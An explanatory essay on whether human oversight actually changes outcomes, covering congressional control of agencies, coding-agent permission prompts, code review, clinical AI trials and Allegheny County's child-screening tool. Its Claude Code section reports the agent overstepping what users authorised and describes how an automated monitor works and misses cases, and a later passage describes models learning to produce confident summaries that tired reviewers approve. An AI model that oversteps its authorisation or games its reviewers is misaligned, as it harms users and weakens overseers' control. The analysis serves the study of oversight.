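# Whether human oversight still changes outcomes when only its procedures are sure to continue

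## What it means for oversight to have causal influence

Human oversight is the supervision of a system by one or more people, who usually have the authority to change how the system runs or what effects it has. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition. The definition covers a radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan, a court that supervises a surveillance programme and a regulator who certifies an aircraft.

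People who oversee a system work through procedures, which are formal steps for checking it, such as an approval, an audit, a report or a duty to monitor. Procedures are easy to observe because they leave signatures, minutes and logs, but their effect is much harder to observe. A committee can meet every month and a supervisor can sign every form while the system does exactly what it would have done without them. The broadest claim of this kind is called gradual disempowerment, the argument that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, even while the institutions remain in place.

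An overseer has causal influence on an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the overseer judged differently or been absent. The counterfactual test is to change or remove the overseer's judgement, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

Removing an overseer and changing the overseer's judgement can give different answers about whether oversight has influence. Suppose a bank's program recommends loans and an officer must sign each one. Lending stops without an officer, so the officer's presence matters. But if the officer signs whatever the program recommends, automatic approval would release the same loans to the same people, so the officer's judgement has no influence. When a signature is compulsory, the useful comparison is between the overseer and automatic approval of every recommendation.

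Oversight can have causal influence and still make outcomes worse. An officer who keeps overturning sound recommendations has a lot of influence, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. They judge oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. That standard is also counterfactual, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the oversight.

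### Gates and switches

Writers on automation often distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the person's causal role rather than position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without their contribution. When the process produces results by default, a person on the loop can stop it, alter it or override its results.

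They locate the break between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but if the human stays silent, the level-5 system does nothing while the level-6 system goes ahead.

One person can be a gate for some decisions and a switch for others. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, which makes the driver a gate. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which makes the driver a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for a human to correct, but someone who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still influences how it works. Similarly, an auditor who reads last week's logs can influence only later decisions.

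A compulsory signature is a gate "however routine" it is, as Baum and Laux put it. The signature is causally necessary because somebody designed the process to halt without it, even if the signatory never reads the page. Its necessity is therefore no evidence that the signatory exercised judgement. Baum and Laux accordingly deny that clicking "approve" on everything makes someone an overseer, and they reserve "human oversight" for a switch role held by someone prepared and able to intervene. Ordinary usage is wider, and an approval counts as an oversight procedure in the sense given above.

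A switch raises the opposite puzzle. On Baum and Laux's account, someone who watches a process attentively and lets it run makes no causal difference to that particular output, because the process would have run by default anyway. They do not conclude that the watching is useless. The watcher would have prevented a defective output, and much of oversight consists in the fact that they would have done so. An alert operator and a sleeping one get identical results as long as every output is good, and the difference between them shows only when something goes wrong.

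Their analysis concerns single outputs. It does not rule out another kind of influence, in which whoever produces the outputs behaves differently because someone is watching.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and derive what it requires of the person doing the oversight. They argue that an oversight person is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

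The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, that may mean a stop button. For a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or an organisation that by default ignores what the overseer does.

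Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well: what the system is doing, which risks are close, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge need not be perfect. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, and exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander, the arrangement doesn't meet this condition, however good the controls are. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job. An admissions overseer who deliberately marks down applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to cause the harm the role is meant to prevent.

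Sterz and colleagues argue that the conditions other than intention together make a person morally responsible. A person without them cannot fairly be blamed. Gaube and colleagues describe what happens when an organisation assigns the blame anyway: people are held responsible for harm they lack the agency to prevent, and outsiders wrongly believe that humans are in control.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and ordinary work weakens them. Time pressure reduces an overseer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, their power, since no one can use an override that is available for only a split second. Even accountability can discourage justified overrides. An overseer who must file a report after each override, and expects trouble justifying it, may let a doubtful output pass.

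The best-known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an earlier definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reliable system makes this more likely, because it is rational to attend to something else when the machine is nearly always right. When months pass without bad consequences, people may also develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. The output can also act as an anchor. For example, a judge who sees a high risk score may notice mainly the facts that agree with it. One suggested remedy is to withhold the output until the person has reached a view.

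To test whether the human check is independent, Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means. Their example is an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that they have come to judge which patients are in danger the same way the system does. The clinician can still override the system, but is less likely to notice the kind of patient it misses.

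Causal power is the capacity to make a difference, while causal influence is a difference actually made. A lifeguard may meet all four conditions and still rescue no one on a day when nobody gets into trouble. A dummy security camera meets none of them but may keep thieves away as long as they believe it is real. The conditions are good evidence about whether an overseer could catch a fault, but weaker evidence about how many faults there would have been, or about who avoided making them and why.

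### Formal structure and actual work

In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan suggested an influential explanation for why an organisation would keep a procedure that has no effect. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because laws, professions and public opinion treat those structures as signs of a properly run organisation. A planning department or an evaluation scheme brings legitimacy, and with it money and protection, whether or not it improves the work.

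But external rules often fit the daily work badly, and they can contradict one another. In Meyer and Rowan's account, organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while letting the work follow its own course. Close inspection would expose the gap, so evaluation tends to become ceremonial too. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because members presume that everyone is acting in good faith. A procedure's long survival is therefore poor evidence that it affects the work, because its value to the organisation may lie entirely in how it looks from outside.

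Manheim and Homewood (2025) observe in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that in some automated systems "humans are included to check a box", although nobody designed the system to take account of their judgement. They accept that a human approver can exercise real control if someone designs for it and can argue that the design works. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, fear that organisations will keep nominal oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinise what machines recommend. This mechanism is plausible, but how often it occurs is an open question, and their perspective piece offers no estimate.

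Oversight done for display can also have influence. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) discusses the symbolic side of oversight by the US Congress and points out that gathering information takes resources. A legislator who commits those resources signals how much they value a policy change. An agency that notices may adjust, even if the hearing was only for show.

### Few sanctions and firm control

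Scholars of Congress have also long argued over the difficulty of inferring influence from a public record. Congress delegates a great deal to federal agencies, and observers around 1980 commonly thought it had lost control of them. Their evidence was that Congress held few oversight hearings, approved appointments and budgets with little scrutiny, and knew little about what the agencies did.

In 1982, the economists Weingast and Moran replied in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that the same evidence fits the opposite conclusion. In their account, congressional committees reward cooperative agencies through the budget and influence appointments long before the confirmation hearing. Committee staff monitor agencies informally. Congress holds hearings and investigations in reserve as punishments, a "club behind the door". Agencies that know about this threat comply, so Congress seldom has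 to carry it out, and outsiders see less of the threat the better it works.

Oversight has a deterrence effect when those under it expect an objection and act in advance to avoid it. Observational equivalence means that two different causes produce the same visible record. For example, a file may contain hardly any objections either because strong oversight deterred nearly every fault or because oversight was absent and caught nothing.

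Weingast and Moran saw that they needed other evidence and looked for it at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. In the late 1970s the press treated the FTC as the prime example of an agency out of control. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, Weingast and Moran (1983) compared the hypothesis that the agency acted independently with the hypothesis that Congress controlled it. Like the counterfactual test, their approach was to find a change in what the overseers wanted and see whether the agency's output changed with it.

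The measure of senators' preferences was the rating each received from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group. These ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. From 1964 to 1976, when the average rating on the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC was higher, a larger share of FTC cases fell under the newer Truth-in-Lending Act and a smaller share under older statutes, such as those on fur and wool labelling. After the 1976 election the subcommittee's membership turned over almost completely. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, the FTC had been obeying its overseers all along, and the public clash of 1979 came about because the subcommittee changed faster than the agency could.

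The political scientist Terry Moe attacked the theory of congressional dominance in 1987. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) quotes him as writing that it offers "little more than an assertion" backed by reference to rewards and sanctions and their supposed power. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of unsigned student notes with a warning about their accuracy, gives his reasons in more detail. Explaining how control could work does not show that it exists. Congress's sanctions may also be weaker than they look, because the president makes the appointments, new laws are hard to pass, and a budget cut is an odd punishment for an agency that enforces too little. The notes credit the FTC's activism largely to President Nixon, who appointed two chairmen in succession to clean it up. If so, the subcommittee's ratings and the FTC's caseload may have moved together without one causing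 the other. The companion notes, Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, add that the statistics in the 1983 article had serious problems and that Weingast and Moran redid the work with a colleague in 1986.

Moe's objection is logically correct. Because weak and strong oversight can be observationally equivalent, silence proves neither, and anyone who claims deterrence has to show what would have happened without it. The FTC study has more evidence than silence, but it cannot exclude a common cause.

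Later research has not settled the matter, but it has made clearer that more procedure can go with less influence. Clinton, Lewis, and Selin (2014) found that when more committees help monitor an agency, Congress has less influence over the agency's policy than the president does. Involving more committees gives each member a platform but reduces Congress's ability to act together.

The other concerns the size of the effect. Ban and Hill studied improper payments, which federal agencies should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Both parties agree that these payments are a problem, and they came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. When a committee called an agency's officials to testify about them, the agency's measured rate of improper payments tended to rise that year, probably because officials started looking harder, and then fell in later years. The fall was small. The White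 House budget office has counted a drop of 1 per cent a year in one programme as a success, and the average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of that. The mean rate across audited programmes rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021.

Ban and Hill interpret their results as a sign that Congress has only weak control, but they note that they measured the effect of one more hearing on agencies that already know Congress could act. Comparing these agencies cannot show how much the standing threat of action achieves, because they all face the same threat.

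### Two reviewers with the same record

An example with invented numbers shows how large the hidden part of a reviewer's influence can be. Reviewers A and B each see 1,000 proposals and approve 991. Suppose every rejected proposal was faulty, and that without any reviewer 100 faulty proposals would pass in each setting. Reviewer A's submitters fear rejection and have cleaned up their work, so only 10 faulty proposals arrive, and A catches 9. Reviewer B's submitters don't fear rejection, so all 100 faulty proposals arrive, and B catches 9.

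| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 991 | 991 |
| Override rate (share rejected) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Faulty proposals submitted | 10 | 100 |
| Faulty proposals caught | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty proposals that pass | 1 | 91 |
| Faulty proposals prevented, out of 100 | 99 | 9 |

A prevents eleven times as many faults as B, and anyone who reads only the approvals and rejections will find no difference between them. The reason is easy to write down. Let F be the number of faulty proposals that would pass with no reviewer, f the number that submitters still send in, and c the share of those that the reviewer catches. Then:

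faults prevented = F − (1 − c) × f

This is 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 99 for A and 100 − 0.91 × 100 = 9 for B. The record contains only the product c × f, which is 9 in both settings. It does not give c or f separately and contains nothing about F.

F is the weak point, and Moe's objection applies to it. The example assumes that 100 faulty proposals would have passed without A. If A's submitters were careful and would have sent in only 10 faulty proposals anyway, then F is 10, A has prevented 9, and there was no deterrence.

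The example also shows that the result of the counterfactual test depends on whether submitters know the reviewer has been replaced. If A is secretly replaced with a stamp that approves everything, submitters are still afraid, so 10 faulty proposals arrive and all 10 pass, 9 more than before. If B is secretly replaced in the same way, 100 pass, which is also 9 more than before. In the short run, secret replacement therefore makes the two reviewers look equally useful. If A is replaced openly, submitters lose their fear, and once they have adjusted, 100 faulty proposals pass. That is 99 more than before, made up of the 9 that A was catching and the 90 that A was deterring.

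If A stops reading and nobody finds out, the override rate drops to zero, but A's reputation still prevents 90 faults for as long as submitters believe A is reading. The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of influence, whether it is zero or 0.9 per cent.

### Evidence that can separate them

Six kinds of evidence go further than the record of approvals, though each reaches only part of the problem:

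- Planted faults, which are errors that a tester inserts on purpose, measure the catch rate c directly: about 90 per cent for A and 9 per cent for B.
- A natural experiment, an accident or rule change that varies one factor as a deliberate experiment would, can reveal F if, for example, review lapses for a month and submitters know it.
- The time available for each case sets a ceiling on checking, since nobody can assess a long proposal in a few seconds.
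- A comparison of reports with practice reveals whether the overseer was judging the real system or only a description of it.
- Tracing who decided follows an outcome back to the person whose judgement fixed it, who may not be the person who signed.
- The use of a formal power, such as a veto that halted a project, proves that the power was real on that occasion, while its disuse proves nothing either way.

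## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work without step-by-step instructions. It reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, where a single bad command can wipe a database or publish a password. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, waited by default for the user's approval before running each command or modifying a file.

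A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day, and many developers avoid them by writing a standing rule that approves a kind of command in advance or by switching the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let practically anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Commands that passed in these ways ran without anyone being asked to approve them, and they don't appear in approval statistics, which cover only the prompts that someone answered.

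Users approved 97 per cent of the prompts that did appear. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A careful user would approve most of those too. If, hypothetically, one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the user wanted all the others, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent and a user who never read anything would approve 100 per cent. Real users rejected 3 per cent, thirty times as many as this perfect reviewer would, so most of their rejections would have to be for reasons other than danger. The approval rate does not measure how many dangerous commands users rejected or approved.

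### One dangerous command per session

A planted fault avoids this difficulty because the researchers know in advance which command is dangerous. For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

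Testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, an automated check that can take the user's place, which blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

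| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The study measures the catch rate, c in the two-reviewer example, and the testers' result is much closer to Reviewer B's 9 per cent than to Reviewer A's 90. The table also shows how much a person's influence depends on the other safeguards in place. The testers would have stopped 143 dangerous commands with no other safeguard, but only 6 more on top of the automated check, because it had already blocked nearly everything they noticed.

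Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether the planted command's position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start.

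### How far the result carries

The testers were not working on their own projects. Developers who are working on their own projects know which database is live and have something to lose if it disappears, and both should help them catch a dangerous command. On the other hand, a clearly dangerous command in an unrelated task should be easier to spot than real overreach by an agent, which Anthropic's engineers describe as looking like reasonable problem-solving that goes past what the user authorised. Being evaluated usually makes people more careful, but these testers may have concentrated on the coding, which they had reason to think was the point of the test.

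So 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers in general would catch. The finding that the check catches more than people do is more reliable, because developers on real projects would need more than six times the testers' catch rate to match it.

Anthropic also sells the product. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, next to a claim that teams using it ship about 25 per cent more code changes. In a companion article from the company, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that human review of every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions run for hours. This commercial interest makes the study's missing details more important, though it does not make the counts wrong. The announcement does not list the planted commands or say who chose them, and a set that happened to resemble the check's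 own rules would favour the check.

It also gives no false-alarm rate for the study. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic's engineers had separately tested the check on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

The same engineers tested the automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent, or about nine. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them at the prompt, so people do sometimes catch real faults this way. Anthropic called the switch to the automated check "arguably a regression" for a user who reads every prompt carefully.

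### Commands and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. Anthropic cites this difference as evidence that users scrutinise some dialogues more than others. The rejections at least show that users don't approve everything.

The reasons for the rejections are less clear. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, touches too many files, or misunderstands the request. Most developers can spot these problems in a few paragraphs of ordinary language, and they know best what they wanted. Rejecting a plan does change the outcome, since the agent goes on to build something else. But a developer who checks carefully that the agent will build the right thing could still miss a dangerous step in the plan. Planting such a step would test this,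 but Anthropic reports no such test for plans.

People who approve a good plan may check the agent's later actions less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent can depart from its plan, and then only a check on the individual command can stop it.

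### Sessions from real use

Anthropic supplemented the experiment with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

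These sessions avoid the experiment's artificial setting but lack its control. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer habits or different work. A bigger problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that each mode produced 10 seriously harmful sessions in the same total number of sessions, and that the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions but 420 auto ones. The shares would be 6.3 per cent for manual mode and 2.4 per cent for auto mode, although the two were equally safe. These counts are invented and may be nothing like the real ones, but Anthropic does not give the totals needed to rule out this kind of distortion. The result agrees with the experiment but adds little to it.

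### Who decides once a program does the checking

Anthropic introduced the automated check as a preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used the check unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

Actions that only read files skip the check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. A second language model checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It first gives a quick verdict that errs towards blocking, then takes longer to review whatever it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to persuade the model to approve an action. After a block, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts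 return.

For an ordinary command, the user's judgement no longer affects the outcome unless they interrupt. Some of that influence has moved to Anthropic, which writes one fixed set of instructions for all users on how to interpret commands and decide what a user has authorised. Users can edit the lists of systems to trust, kinds of action to block and exceptions. If they leave these lists alone, Anthropic's defaults apply, including more than twenty blocking rules. Administrators can impose auto mode on an organisation or turn it off. According to *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, a user's own rule against a command holds in every mode.

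The user's words also still affect what the check allows, sometimes more than the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent earlier in the session to "clean up the PR", and the check treated that vague request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

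This arrangement concentrates both skill and error, because a gap in the shared instructions affects every session that relies on them, while a careless user endangers only one project. Whoever can find and close that gap has more influence over dangerous commands than any individual user had, and most of the people affected will never know that the decision was made.

Some evidence suggests that users do take up the switch role. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by Anthropic in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often. An interruption changes what the agent does next but, as with rejected plans, may have nothing to do with safety.

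### Reviewing twice as much code

When agents run for hours unattended, people mostly see their work at the end, as a pull request. This is a set of proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The recommendation that people let the agent work and then review the result depends on someone having time to read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study period, output per active developer was 2.09 times its early-2025 level. The total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold,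 which doubled the load on each reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the shares alone can mislead. Combined with that growth, they imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, and that about nine times as many received no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and silently approved roughly twice as many as before, though a silent approval is as ambiguous as a click on a permission prompt.

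He and colleagues found that reversals of earlier changes fell slightly as a share of all pull requests after the human review was lost. If that review had been catching many faults, the share should have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that the human comments had seldom caught anything serious, that the automated reviewers caught as much, or that the faults had yet to surface. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied a single company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and an unusual enthusiasm for them.

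Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, a person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who submitted the code more than the use of AI. Automated review does not clearly reduce people's workload either. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up, although the teams under the most pressure may be the ones that adopt it.

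The same work mentions a company, StrongDM, which tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Whatever the merits of that policy, the company is open about having removed human review.

### Losing practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation affects industrial operators. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Because failures are rare, the operator gets little practice at the work and loses track of what the system is doing. A more reliable machine therefore leaves the operator less prepared to take over, and the failures that do occur are likely to be difficult to handle.

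Bainbridge's argument also gives a reason to distrust early successes. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge feared that the systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). Many of today's code reviewers likewise learned by writing code. Their catch rate in a test is therefore weak evidence of how well later reviewers will do if they have spent their careers approving an agent's work.

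If, as the findings on session length suggest, people catch 17 per cent of dangerous commands when fresh and 5 per cent after 50 permission prompts, then sparing them the routine prompts should sharpen their attention to the rest. Bainbridge's argument predicts that it will also dull their skill. The gain in attention would show within an afternoon, while the loss of skill could take years to appear, so a company that measured only the short-term effect would conclude that automation was improving its reviewers.

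Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on declining skill and vigilance among users of automation, and developers' accounts of losing touch with code they are supposed to review. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is already under way. This difference is real, but it does not show how much skill people lose. Much of their evidence comes from self-reports or from other tasks, such as writing essays with a language model, so the claim that overseeing coding agents degrades the overseer is still more a well-supported worry than a measured effect.

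Developers often train models on users' reactions, so a strict reviewer's rejections could in principle have a deterrent effect, teaching a model to stop proposing what the reviewer rejects. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the same process could have the opposite effect. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training treats the approvals as success, and the model produces more such summaries. They present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

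Skill seems to protect only partly against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. If automation deprives people of the practice that makes them experienced, it removes some of this protection. The experiment did not test whether this happens, and its rate of wrong suggestions was deliberately high.

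### Judging before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Organisations could routinely plant errors and give reviewers a break or retraining when they miss one, or have them do some of the work without AI to maintain their skills. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's output.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested that last idea in a randomised trial. The researchers asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice on each from an AI system that was supposedly 96 per cent accurate. They had edited the advice so that it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of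 the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction. Half the participants saw the advice before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81.45 per cent in the first block to 58.33 per cent in the last. Judging the sounds before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, participants who did so scored 52.08 per cent, about the same as guessing, while those who saw the advice at once scored 64.58 per cent. Yet the first group's initial, unaided answers had shown no significant decline across the blocks, so they could still classify the sounds but then switched from correct answers to the machine's wrong ones.

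Only 12.5 per cent of participants reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5 per cent did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for the disagreement because they had been told how accurate the system was.

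In the last block, copying the advice would have scored zero, so every correct answer was due to the participants' own judgement, but they would have done better without the system. In the first block, copying the advice would have scored 90 per cent, and the participants' overrides lowered the result to 81. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and machine together should outperform the machine alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. The participants missed the first standard while the system worked well and the second once it began to fail.

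The trial was small, with 24 people in each group, and 37.5 per cent of the participants were students. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, and the system collapsed faster than most real ones would. The trial is good evidence that judging first does not reliably solve the problem, but much weaker evidence that it does harm. Schlicker and colleagues add that the habit might still help physicians keep their diagnostic skills over years of working with AI, which a single session could not show.

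## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Participants in the heart-sound trial could classify the recordings but abandoned correct answers when a machine disagreed. Call workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept to their own judgement better when a software fault put wrong risk scores for real families on their screens.

### From a call to an investigation

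Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. Most other calls allege neglect, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family or close the matter. The worker has the caller's account and the county's own records, which contain hundreds of items on matters such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. In August 2016 the county added the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20.

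As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the tool predicts how likely each child in the case is to be placed in a home outside the family and how likely someone is to call the hotline about the child again. The worker sees only the highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval. In the terms used earlier, the worker is a gate for ordinary calls, while for flagged calls investigation is the default and the worker and supervisor together hold a switch.

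### Wrong scores on real calls

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zero for families that did have records, so the model had calculated their scores from incomplete information. The fault affected particular calls rather than particular workers, and the correct records were still available to anyone who looked them up.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool launched, with those from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 calls covering 27,575 child records. For calls after the launch, they had both the score on the worker's screen and the score the model should have produced.

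The tool changed which families the county investigated. Workers investigated 58 per cent of the highest-risk cases before the launch and 71 per cent afterwards. The overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent, since the county investigates roughly as many families as it has staff for.

However, workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. If they had relied on the score alone, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This is a fairly independent check because investigators never see the score, but it covers only the families they visited, not those whose cases the workers closed.

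An override rate could not have shown this. Workers closed 34 per cent of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but they could have reached that figure by spotting bad scores, by closing cases at random or by closing cases because their caseloads were full. The rate does not measure whether workers overrode the scores that were wrong. The fault made it possible to check this, as a planted fault would, but it was accidental and involved real families.

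### What the fault can and cannot measure

Two years later, in their second paper titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) applied a stricter method to the same data. They used a regression on 23,626 calls to compare cases with the same correct score, kind of allegation, month and worker. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for calls whose displayed score was too low as for correctly scored calls (coefficient 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.64).

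They also found that the fault was not random, since they could partly predict the errors from features of the case. Investigated families whose scores were too low had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. One likely reason is that a query that wrongly returns zero leaves out the most information when a family has a long record. So these families were riskier than even their correct scores suggested, and workers may have been responding to that extra risk.

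This weakens some conclusions more than others. The finding that workers used other information still holds, because they must have learned what made the families riskier from something other than the displayed number. The fault is much less useful for measuring how strongly the number influenced them. Of the 2,849 calls that should have carried the mandatory label, 1,958 did not, and workers investigated the labelled and unlabelled calls at about the same rate. The label could still have had an effect, because if the unlabelled families were the more worrying ones, workers might have investigated them even more often with the label.

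There is little evidence about the opposite error, a label that should not have appeared. In the 2020 paper, workers investigated 57 per cent of wrongly labelled cases, compared with 66 per cent of all labelled ones. The later paper includes only 41 calls with a wrong label, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of nine points. Fogliato and colleagues instead see hints of automation bias. A wrong label seemed to make an investigation more likely and the investigations less likely to lead to services, though neither result was statistically significant. Workers also had to persuade a supervisor before ignoring a wrong label, but needed no permission to investigate a family with a low score.

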